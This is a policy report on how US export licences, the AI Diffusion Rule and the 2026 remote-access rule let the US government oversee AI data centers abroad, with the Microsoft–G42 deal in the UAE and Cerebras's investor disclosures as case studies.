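# US export licences as a means of overseeing AI data centers abroad

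## How an export licence reaches a data center abroad

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient in another country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. It does so under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since October 2022 the EAR have covered the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), at first for shipments to China and later for shipments to many other countries. Developers train large AI models in data centers that hold thousands of these chips, so licensing the chips lets the US government influence where those data centers are located, who may use them and how their operators secure them.

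Suppose that a US company wants to train a large model in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Someone must obtain permission to bring several thousand controlled chips into the UAE, and BIS can refuse that permission or attach terms to it. US export law has no licence for training itself, so any requirements the US government wants to place on the training run through export licensing must be terms on the hardware. Those terms bind the parties to the hardware transaction, which may not include the company if it rents time on the chips from an Emirati operator instead of buying them.

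### The chips and the countries

Each entry on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and assemblies that contain them. Some servers fall under another number because of unrelated features, such as encryption. If these servers contain a controlled chip, extra paragraphs whose labels end in ".z" apply. BIS corrected those paragraphs in March 2024. According to Mondaq (2024), a mistake in an earlier rule meant that a server containing a controlled chip could avoid a licence requirement.

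BIS grades chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The calculation takes a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

If a chip handles several number formats, the format with the highest TPP counts. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for AI training, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The strictest category, 3A090.a, begins at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area. BIS revised these limits in its October chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after it learned that some chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as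 well as those inside.

TPP adds up across chips, so a threshold for a whole data center can be converted into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, by dividing it by 15,800. The threshold that matters most in the rules of late 2026 is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would score roughly 1.6 billion. TPP is a rate and does not account for how long the chips run, so a TPP limit restricts the size of a cluster, but a developer can still train a larger model on a given cluster by running it for more months.

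Whether a chip above the limits needs a licence then depends on where it is going. The EAR sort countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners, while the D groups cover countries of concern, including D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are all in D:5, along with 18 others by the Vanguard's count. The October 2022 controls applied to China. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The extension covered most of the Middle East, including the UAE, which is why exporting these chips to a data center in Abu Dhabi came to require a licence from BIS.

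The list of destinations has since changed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the requirement worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. The rule of 19 November 2026 that removed it also restored the requirement for the three D groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

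BIS considers where the recipient is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports guidance of 31 May 2026 that a subsidiary of a company based in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the requirement by setting up a subsidiary in a country that faces none. Headquarters can also affect whether a licence is granted. Mondaq notes that, under the April 2024 review policy for one set of end-use controls, BIS presumed approval for end users based in the United States or a favoured country, provided they had no majority owner in D:5 or Macau, and presumed denial for those based in D:5 or Macau. Our company in Abu Dhabi would be in a good position when applying.

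### Why a chip made in Taiwan falls under US rules

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and they may go from Taiwan to the Gulf without entering the United States. US jurisdiction over them comes from the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it is made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a direct product. A factory's whole output of advanced chips can therefore fall under US rules if the factory relies on American design software or production machines. In its January 2025 rule, BIS called it "extremely challenging" to exceed the performance limits without US technology, software and tools, so the foreign direct product rule probably covers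 nearly every chip that a foreign buyer would want for training.

An item subject to the EAR does not always need an export licence. The seller has to check its classification, destination, end use and end user to find out whether it does, and an exception may still apply. The licence requirements for the Abu Dhabi data center are the same as for a shipment there from California, except that a shipment between two foreign countries is legally a "reexport".

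A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so when it is built into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An Emirati operator therefore cannot escape the rules by buying finished machines from a non-American assembler. Once the machines are in place, handing them to a new user in the same country, or putting them to a new use, can count as an "in-country transfer", the third kind of movement that BIS regulates.

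### A licence with conditions

A licence covers the items, end uses and parties in the application, and BIS may narrow it by adding conditions. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review applications and recommend approval with conditions. The ordinary limit for deciding an application is 90 days, but the clock stops while the applicant considers conditions that BIS has proposed, which leaves time to negotiate. If BIS would otherwise reject an application, the Secretary of State can ask the host government for assurances about how the recipient will use the items.

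Under BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on licensing, the exporter is responsible for all licence conditions except those directed at someone else in the transaction. The exporter must tell each party in writing which conditions apply to it and, where the licence requires it, obtain a written acknowledgment. BIS's conditions thus reach the data center operator in Abu Dhabi through the chip seller.

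A developer that only rents the machines is one step further removed from the licence. If the licence names the developer as an end user or directs a condition at it, the developer clearly has a duty to comply. Otherwise, the operator has to impose the restriction by contract, and BIS would look first to the operator and the exporter if something went wrong. The developer could still be liable, because the Act also makes it unlawful to cause or aid a breach, but the licence would give much weaker control over the training run than if it bound the developer directly.

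Licences generally allow shipments for four years, and BIS will consider more time for multi-year projects. Part 750 sets no end date for the conditions on delivered chips, so a condition on who may use them can outlast the delivery and presumably the licence itself. However, if chips of that kind later qualify for a licence exception or no longer need a licence, any conditions that would not apply under the new arrangement stop binding the exporter and the foreign recipient, though earlier breaches remain punishable. Relaxing the licence requirement can therefore release a data center operator from promises it made to get its chips.

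### A licence exception

A licence exception allows an exporter to ship without a licence if the shipment meets terms that BIS publishes in the EAR. BIS usually makes no individual decision. Mondaq describes two exceptions for less sensitive chips as they stood in April 2024. The one for D:5 destinations required the exporter to notify BIS and wait 25 days for clearance, while the one for D:1 and D:4 destinations required no notice. Both required a written purchase order, and neither covered chips for data centers.

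A licence exception binds anyone who relies on it, for as long as it remains in the rules. Its terms determine which duties continue after delivery. An exception that covers only the shipment imposes few later duties, whereas one that requires the recipient to keep meeting certain standards could impose many. In either case, the chip stays subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and a later sale or change of use may need separate permission.

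### Approval of the data center itself

Under validated end user (VEU) status, BIS vets a recipient in advance, and suppliers can then ship to it repeatedly without applying for a licence each time. The programme long predates the AI boom. BIS extended it to data centers in specified destinations in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule then divided that status into a universal and a national kind, each with its own access and security conditions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

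The approved company makes the promises and must keep them for as long as it holds the status. Of the four instruments, this seems the best suited to overseeing a working data center, because the duties concern how the data center operates and fall on the company that operates it. BIS can also take the status away, as it did with some companies in December 2024. But the November 2026 rule abolished the data center version and kept only the general VEU programme, the National Law Review reports.

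### An end-use control

An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on how an item will be used, or for whom. It can apply in countries where a chip would otherwise need no licence. The main example is section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that gives companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP.

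The control still applies after the chips have been delivered. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale reads it as covering anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips don't move. If the Emirati operator in our example installed its chips lawfully and then rented 800 H100s to a Chinese company, it would be providing about 12.6 million TPP and would need a licence at that point. The duty has no expiry date. However, WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the power to regulate computing services in this way.

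Section 744.24 requires almost nothing of a US company training its own model. The company may have to tell its supplier who owns it and who it is working for, because a data center that cannot supply this information is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. But the model's size, its capabilities and the tests the developer runs on it are irrelevant.

BIS had already addressed the use of chips for training in a May 2025 policy statement. According to the 2025 Mondaq article, the statement warned suppliers about chips for data centers that train models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries. BIS treated such a deal as a red flag that the model might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Here too, BIS was concerned with who the customer was and what it intended to do.

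### What a breach can cost

The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, part of the Export Control Reform Act, makes it unlawful to violate a licence, do anything it prohibits or fail to do anything it requires. Federal law therefore backs a licence condition, but not a promise in a press release or a company's safety policy. Part 764 of the EAR contains the regulations on violations, including a procedure for companies to report their own.

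A court can punish a wilful breach with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness. The Act allows a fine for each violation of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI hardware the greater figure is twice the value, so the maximum fine on a $300 million shipment would be $600 million. The Commerce Department can also revoke the offender's licence and bar it from exporting controlled items. These civil penalties require notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

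BIS can also act more quickly by revising, suspending or revoking a licence, which Part 750 allows it to do without notice, and it can order a shipment in transit to turn back. A company would find this hard to fight in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the ordinary statutory provisions on judicial review of agencies. But revocation works best before the chips arrive. Once they are installed, the threat is mainly to future orders. BIS considers each party's reliability when it reviews an application, so an operator that broke its licence conditions would have trouble getting replacements or the next generation of chips. That would probably matter more than a fine to an Emirati company with few assets in the United States.

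Export controls still apply to chips after they are installed. It is unlawful to use, store, sell or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it, unless BIS has authorised the activity. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) notes that the matching provision of the EAR, General Prohibition 10, applies to US and non-US persons alike. A serious breach could therefore leave a data center with machines that its American suppliers may not repair and its American tenants may not use. However, in its guidance of 31 May 2026 on companies based in embargoed countries, BIS (2026) told bona fide data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips already in place, "until further notice".

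A provision on false statements may be as useful for oversight as the fines. Under Part 750, a licence obtained by a false or misleading statement is void from the day of issue. The Act also treats every statement to the Commerce Department about a licence as a continuing one, so a company must immediately report in writing any material change in the facts or its intentions. If the applicant had told BIS that an Abu Dhabi cluster would serve one US developer, it could not later add another customer without telling BIS, even if no licence condition barred other customers.

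Before BIS issues a licence, it can check that the recipient is who it claims to be, and it considers in its decision whether the end user or its government prevented the check. After delivery, the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* allows verification visits, inspection of books and records, and investigations abroad where applicable law permits. How often BIS can use these powers depends on its staffing. The powers cover tracing goods and examining records. They do not mention testing AI models, though a licence condition could in principle require a developer to keep records about a model.

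### Why the conditions are mostly secret

The same section of the Act that gives BIS these powers also requires the government to withhold licence applications, the licences themselves and information about licensing decisions from the public, even in response to freedom of information requests. The Secretary of Commerce may release them only if the Secretary finds that doing so serves the national interest. A congressional committee with jurisdiction can see them if its chairman or ranking minority member asks, but it may not publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has access under similar limits.

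The government is restricted in what it can disclose about export licences because an application may contain commercial information such as prices, customers and technical plans. This makes the system hard to judge from outside. Licensees can talk about their own licences, so most of what the public knows about the conditions on particular data centers comes from company statements and leaks. Companies have an interest in describing their safeguards as strict, and a leak may concern a draft that later changed.

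BIS's general publications give a little information about its requirements. *Standard License Condition FAQs* lists phrases that the agency stopped routinely adding to licences in December 2014 because the EAR already imposed the same limits, including a ban on reexport without permission and a restriction to the stated end use and end users. The absence of such a phrase from a leaked licence would therefore not show that the limit didn't apply. In January 2026, BIS published its policy on applications to sell certain advanced chips to China. Applicants had to list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, show that the recipient would screen its customers to keep out unauthorised users, and have an outside laboratory in the United States test the chips to confirm what they could do.

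## The first Gulf licences and the Microsoft–G42 assurances, 2023–2024

When BIS extended its chip controls beyond China in October 2023, the licence requirement covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia because both were in Country Group D:4. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a country in that group was exempt if it also belonged to A:5 or A:6, which contain more trusted partners, but neither Gulf state did. Microsoft therefore needed a licence to install advanced chips in its own data center in the UAE, as an Emirati company did to buy them.

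US officials and members of Congress feared that China would benefit from Gulf data centers. A buyer might resell the chips or ship them onward, which is known as diversion, or a Chinese company might use the chips over the internet while they stayed in the Gulf. Licensing is fairly effective against diversion, because BIS can vet the buyer and forbid resale, but less effective against remote use. BIS could put a condition about customers in a particular licence, but it had no general rule against renting computing power to Chinese companies until November 2026.

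Much of the concern was about Group 42 (G42), an AI holding company in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's national security adviser oversees it, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the Chinese ties of G42 and its chief executive, Peng Xiao. NBC Miami reported that Gallagher said that year he was glad to see G42 reducing its investments in Chinese companies.

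### The deal of April 2024

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the two companies would expand data center capacity across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. They also promised to support a $1 billion fund for software developers.

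According to the business news service EnterpriseAM, G42 also agreed to cut its ties with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms and computing equipment, and to sell all its Chinese investments under a "US national security agreement". This may be the assurance agreement with Microsoft under another name, or a separate promise to the US government, which Washington could enforce more easily than a promise made to Microsoft.

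*The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reported in June 2024 that the White House gave Huawei's removal as its reason for welcoming the investment. The move to Azure would have helped, because a company that runs its systems on Microsoft's cloud has less need for Huawei's machines. However, Microsoft's announcement did not mention Huawei or China. Public information about the removal of Chinese equipment comes from officials and the press, and it does not include an inventory of what G42 removed or an account of who checked.

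### What is known of the assurance agreement

The companies attached a contract to the investment and called it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The name is misleading because the parties are Microsoft and G42, although Microsoft consulted the US and UAE governments closely on the text. Microsoft's later post, *Microsoft's $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE* (2025), describes the agreement as a binding framework between two private companies. In the April 2024 announcement, Microsoft said the agreement gave "assurances" to both governments. G42's press release used nearly the same sentence but omitted the word "binding".

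In the 2025 post Microsoft listed the areas in which both companies must meet or exceed US standards:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- "Know Your Customer" checks, which establish who a customer is before the operator serves it

Physical security and customer checks address the two fears about China. Guards, locks and stock records make it harder to remove chips from a building, and customer checks can stop a Chinese company from renting them under another name. Cybersecurity protects whatever is on the machines, including any model weights stored there.

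Microsoft did not name model weights in its list, though they could fall under technology transfer. The Japan Times (2024) reported that a second phase of the deal would involve transferring both export-restricted chips and model weights. The protection of weights may be the most important term that outsiders can't see, because a thief who copied an advanced model's weights would have the model without needing the chips that trained it.

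The public also knows little about auditing. Microsoft says it has built a "strong compliance infrastructure" based on industry practice and auditing standards. It does not say who carries out the audits, how often, or whether either government receives the results. It also does not identify the "US standards", the penalty for a breach, the court or tribunal that would hear a dispute, or how long the duties last. Neither company has published the text of the assurances.

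Responsible AI is the only item on the list that might affect how a developer trains or tests a model. G42 spoke of "world-leading standards in AI safety and security", which is too vague to test. In February 2025 Microsoft, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university set up a Responsible AI Future Foundation, but Microsoft describes the foundation's work as research and the development of ethical frameworks. Based on what the companies have disclosed, an approved customer could train a dangerous model in one of these data centers without breaking the agreement, as long as it kept the model secure.

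The agreement may apply more widely than a licence for particular shipments, because Microsoft said it would raise the security of the companies' "joint international infrastructure". Many African countries were outside the D groups, so in 2024 the companies could have sent chips there without a BIS licence. In those countries, the agreement might have been the only security requirement with any connection to the US government.

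### Who could enforce the promises

Microsoft could enforce the agreement as a contract. Its seat on G42's board also gave it information about the company, and it could presumably restrict G42's use of Azure if the contract allowed. But as a minority shareholder, Microsoft did not control G42, and it had a lot to lose from a quarrel. It expected to have spent more than $4.6 billion on data centers in the UAE by the end of 2025, on top of its stake in G42.

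As Microsoft describes the contract, the US government was not a party to it. Whether the government could sue over a broken promise would depend on the unpublished text. It could refuse a licence, or copy the promises into one as conditions, which would make them enforceable under federal law. Even without such conditions, Microsoft might have to tell BIS if it had relied on the agreement when applying for chips and G42 later abandoned its customer checks.

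The UAE government received the same assurances and has legal authority over G42 that Washington lacks. But it would have been enforcing those assurances against a company chaired by its own national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, so it is hard to see it acting as an independent check. Its main reason to want the assurances kept was that it wanted more American chips.

G42's wish for more chips gave its private contract with Microsoft much of its force. If G42 were to let a Chinese company use its machines, the contract might make it pay damages, which a rich state-backed company could afford. But if the US government found out, it could also refuse to license later shipments. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so an operator that wants to stay competitive has to keep applying for licences. The amount of computing power at stake was also growing. Microsoft's next UAE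 licences, in September 2025, covered nearly three times as much as all the chips it had brought in under the earlier ones.

The same threat put pressure on Microsoft to police its partner, since a breach by G42 could cost Microsoft its own licences.

The threat of losing access to American chips works only if the US government can discover a breach and is willing to act on it. The White House liked the deal because it had pushed Huawei out, and an operator that could no longer buy American chips might well go back to Huawei. G42 could reasonably have guessed that the US government would overlook a minor breach rather than risk that. The threat also depends on BIS continuing to require licences, or some other approval that it can withdraw.

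### Objections in Congress

The most detailed objection came on 10 July 2024, in a letter to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, that the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published. The letter was from two Republicans, Michael McCaul, who chaired that committee, and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor at the select committee on China. They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to companies linked to China, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They also noted that the UAE's president had just visited Beijing and had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

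McCaul and Moolenaar understood the deal to have two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. Negotiations on the second, which would send such technology to the UAE, were already under way. The chairmen did not ask the administration to cancel the deal, but they wanted "significantly more robust" safeguards for the second phase and made several requests:

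- The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the US intelligence agencies, should examine G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, the Chinese military and the rest of the Chinese state.
- It should also assess the risk that US technology would reach China through the partnership, including research and engineering knowledge as well as hardware.
- The committees should see the results before any technology, services or research went to G42.
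- Officials should brief the committees on the planned safeguards before the second phase began.

The request about engineering knowledge concerns something that export licences for chips do little to control. An engineer who learns to run a large training cluster in Abu Dhabi can take that knowledge to another employer, and no inspection of the data center would reveal that this had happened.

The chairmen also complained that the administration was moving ahead without consulting Congress and without clear regulations. They wanted a framework for deciding "if, when, how and with whom" the United States would share chips and model weights. They had a good case about the lack of regulations, because anyone assessing the safeguards in July 2024 had to rely on an unpublished contract and confidential licences. BIS did not publish security standards for foreign data centers until that autumn,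 when it opened its validated end user programme to them.

Bloomberg's *GOP Lawmakers Call for Intelligence Probe of Microsoft G42 Deal* (2024) and Alper and Bing's *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* (2024) reported the request as a demand that the administration look into G42's links to China. The request was not binding, since Congress does not vote on individual chip licences. However, McCaul could have used his powers as a committee chairman to ask for the confidential licence conditions and read them.

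Microsoft gave its fullest public answer in its 2025 post, saying that it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses of Congress while drafting the assurance agreement, and had changed the text in response to their suggestions. This fits with the letter, in which McCaul and Moolenaar mentioned "numerous productive conversations" with the company. They seem to have aimed their complaint about consultation at the administration. But Microsoft did not say which terms it had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes met the objections. G42's public position rested on its April release, in which it promised to comply with US and international laws on trade and security. This promise could make parts of US law a contractual duty for G42 in places where US law would not otherwise apply.

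### The chips that Microsoft received

The Biden administration licensed chips for the UAE. Microsoft says that it was one of the few companies to obtain such licences, largely because of its work to meet their "cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions". This confirms that the licences themselves contained security conditions, which Microsoft would have had to obey regardless of its contract with G42. Microsoft has not published these conditions.

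Under these licences Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, using a mixture of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s. The A100 is an older training chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16, or 4,992, just inside the strictest category of control. If Microsoft compared the chips on this measure, the total can be converted as follows:

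21,500 × 4,992 ≈ 107 million TPP

107 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 6,800 H100-equivalents

That national total is about nine times the 12 million TPP at which the remote access rule of November 2026 applies, but only about 7% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. If Microsoft spread the chips over several sites, the largest cluster available for a training run would have been smaller.

Microsoft says it uses the chips to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself, and to run applications such as its Copilot assistant. It does not report using them to train large models. For this kind of work, the security of the model weights and the identity of the customers are probably the right things to control, because the decisions that determine what a model can do have already been made elsewhere.

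The Gulf news site AGBI summarised reports that the United States had approved exports to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft would operate and G42 would use. A tenant may have no duties under the licence, but this was less of a problem here because the operator was an American company with most of its business within reach of US courts, and G42 had signed its own security agreement. BIS's conditions would have been much harder to enforce if G42 had owned and run the machines.

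### What Cerebras told its investors

Some of the best public evidence about licence terms comes from Cerebras, a California company that builds AI computers around unusually large chips. G42 owned shares in Cerebras and provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. US securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose its main risks, so Cerebras had to tell investors that it depended on export licences. Companies tend to list even unlikely risks in these disclosures, but they can be liable for false statements of fact.

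In the *Risk Factors* section of its September 2024 prospectus, Cerebras disclosed that BIS had licensed it to supply its CS-2 computers to G42 in the UAE. An earlier 2024 draft discusses the need for licences in the same section but does not mention having one, so BIS may have granted it shortly before the September filing.

According to the disclosure, every system that G42 had bought or ordered up to then was in the United States or going there, and required no export licence. An Emirati company could therefore own powerful AI computers and train models on them without accepting any licence conditions, as long as the machines stayed in the United States. It could then have taken the trained model to the UAE, since BIS did not introduce a control on exporting model weights until January 2025. G42 was already developing models with Cerebras, including Jais, an Arabic language model.

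By May 2026, Cerebras reported having licences to send its CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 systems to G42 and to Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The university had become Cerebras's largest customer, accounting for 62% of its 2025 revenue, compared with 24% for G42, according to the *Risk Factors* in the 2026 filing. The licences required both Cerebras and its customer to accept "rigorous security and compliance obligations to prevent diversion and abuse" of the technology. Cerebras expected to spend money on processes, technology and staff to meet these obligations. It warned that BIS could revoke a licence if either side failed to comply, even after Cerebras had built the machines.

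Cerebras disclosed more than Microsoft did, but still far less than the actual conditions. Its disclosure shows that the customer had duties as well as the exporter, and that BIS was concerned about misuse as well as diversion. "Abuse" could mean access by a Chinese company, military work or something broader. Cerebras did not mention any duty to test a model or report on a training run. It also admitted that it could not ensure that third parties outside its control had complied with the law. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on the exporter to pass conditions on to its customers.

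Both prospectuses mention a separate proposal that would have given the US government some information about AI training. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Some providers would also have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Cerebras was still describing this as a proposed rule in May 2026.

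## The AI Diffusion Rule's limits on where US firms could put their chips, January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The House chairmen had asked for a general framework of this kind the previous July. The rule set public limits on chip exports to most of the world and on the share of their computing power that approved companies could place abroad. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply, but decided shortly before that date not to enforce the rule. No company ever had to keep within the limits, so their effects have to be calculated from the rule's text.

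The rule extended the licence requirement from the three D country groups to every destination, including the UK and Japan. BIS wanted to be able to examine any suspicious transaction, and to know where the chips were, who had them and what they were for. The rule then relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different countries.

### The three groups of countries

The allied group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose countries whose governments worked to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company located in one of these countries could receive unlimited chips under a licence exception if its ultimate parent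 was also based in one of them.

The buyer first had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

For the embargoed group, which was Country Group D:5 and Macau, BIS kept its existing policy of presuming that it would refuse a licence.

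Every other country fell into a middle group, which included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Switzerland and Poland. Buyers there could get the chips in several ways, each with its own limit.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | Who shares the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million a year | about 1,700 | One buyer and its corporate group |
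| Ordinary licences | 790 million in total for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | All licensed buyers in the country |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion in total for 2025–2027 | up to 100,000 | All licensed buyers in the country |
| National VEU status | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to about 320,000 | One company in one country |
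| Universal VEU status | 7% of the company's own total | depends on the company | One company in one country |

The low-volume exception was for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, which BIS did not expect to train leading models. The exporter had to ship the chips directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and send BIS a certificate within 30 days of shipping. It also had to give BIS advance notice of any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. A cluster of 1,700 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold at which BIS controlled a model's weights.

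Anyone who wanted more could apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its allocation of 790 million TPP, and would refuse applications after that. The allocation capped the installed total for all three years. Chips licensed before 2025 did not count towards it, and chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting. A government could get its country's allocation increased by up to 100% if it gave the US government suitable assurances about protecting the chips.

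National VEU status allowed many more chips. BIS set its limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Several companies could hold the status in one country, and their chips did not count against the country's allocation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the middle tier as subject to the limits unless the buyer hosted its computing power somewhere trusted and secure.

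### The location caps

Universal VEU status was for companies based in the allied group, such as Microsoft, Google or a large French cloud provider. A single approval let a company build data centers in any country outside the embargoed group, as long as it told BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new site. The company also had to meet security standards and limit the share of its chips it placed in different parts of the world. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) distinguishes these relative limits from the rule's absolute caps, such as the 50,000 H100-equivalents for a country.

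The exact terms are in paragraph 6 of the guidelines for approved data centers, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, reproduces:

- The company could not transfer or install more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied group, so at least 75% had to stay inside it.
- It could not transfer or install more than 7% in any single country outside the allied group.
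- If it was based in the United States, it could not transfer or install more than 50% outside the United States.

The allied group included the United States, so a US company's chips at home counted towards both the 75% and 50% minimums. A French company had no equivalent duty to keep half its chips in France.

### What BIS would have counted

The caps applied to total processing performance and covered every chip at or above the limits of ECCN 3A090.a, regardless of when the company had acquired it. Older chips such as Microsoft's A100s in the UAE therefore counted.

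A company had to count the chips owned by its parents and subsidiaries along with its own. Rented chips counted toward their owner's total. If an AI developer rented 200,000 H100s in Texas from a cloud company, those chips raised the number that the cloud company could place abroad, but not the number that the developer could. A developer that owned no chips had no caps of its own, although it could rent overseas only what its suppliers' caps left available.

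The limit was based on the chips a company owned, which matters for companies that also rent computing power. For example, if a US company used 1,000,000 H100-equivalents but owned only 300,000 of them, its limit for the UAE would have been 7% of 300,000, or 21,000, even if all the rented chips were in the United States.

The frequently asked questions in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025) confirm that the owner of the chips was the one to apply for VEU status. If another company operated the chips, it needed its own approval. BIS recognised that different companies might own the building, guard it, own the machines and use them, and it could ask each for written assurances.

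The rule tied only the 50% cap to the twice-yearly reporting dates, 1 February and 1 August. Read literally, it would have let a US company exceed 50% between those dates, for example while it was waiting for a large site in Virginia to open. The 25% and 7% caps had no stated measurement date and seem to have applied whenever a company moved or installed chips.

BIS would have depended mainly on the companies' own figures. The rule required a company to account, on each reporting date, for its chips and its total computing power, including chips it had lost, resold or moved. As printed, the site-by-site list of installed chips left out sites outside the allied group. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the 25% and 7% caps applied to those sites. A separate breakdown of total computing power covered them. The company also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries,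 keep records for five years, let BIS inspect its records and facilities, and report any failure to meet the conditions.

BIS could revoke the company's VEU status for a breach, which was a serious threat to a company planning to build data centers in a dozen countries.

### A fleet of one million H100s

Take a US company with universal status that owns 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. The caps would have worked out as follows:

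- At least 500,000 had to be in the United States.
- At most 250,000 could be outside the allied group.
- At most 70,000 could be in the UAE, or in any other single country outside the group.

If the company used its full 250,000 outside the group, it would have to spread them across at least four countries, for instance 70,000 each in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India and 40,000 in Brazil. It could put the remaining 250,000 in Norway, because the rule set no cap for any single country inside the group. If it put none outside the group, it could put all 500,000 in Norway.

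For every chip in the UAE, the company needed more than 13 elsewhere. Companies usually describe large data centers by their power supply, and the ratio carries over if all the company's chips deliver the same performance per watt. A 1-gigawatt site in the UAE would then require a worldwide fleet of:

1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14.3 gigawatts

At least 7.1 gigawatts of the fleet would have to be in the United States. But a new site would probably have newer chips than the rest of the fleet. If those chips delivered twice the performance per watt, a 1-gigawatt site would count for twice as much, and the fleet would have to be nearly 28 gigawatts.

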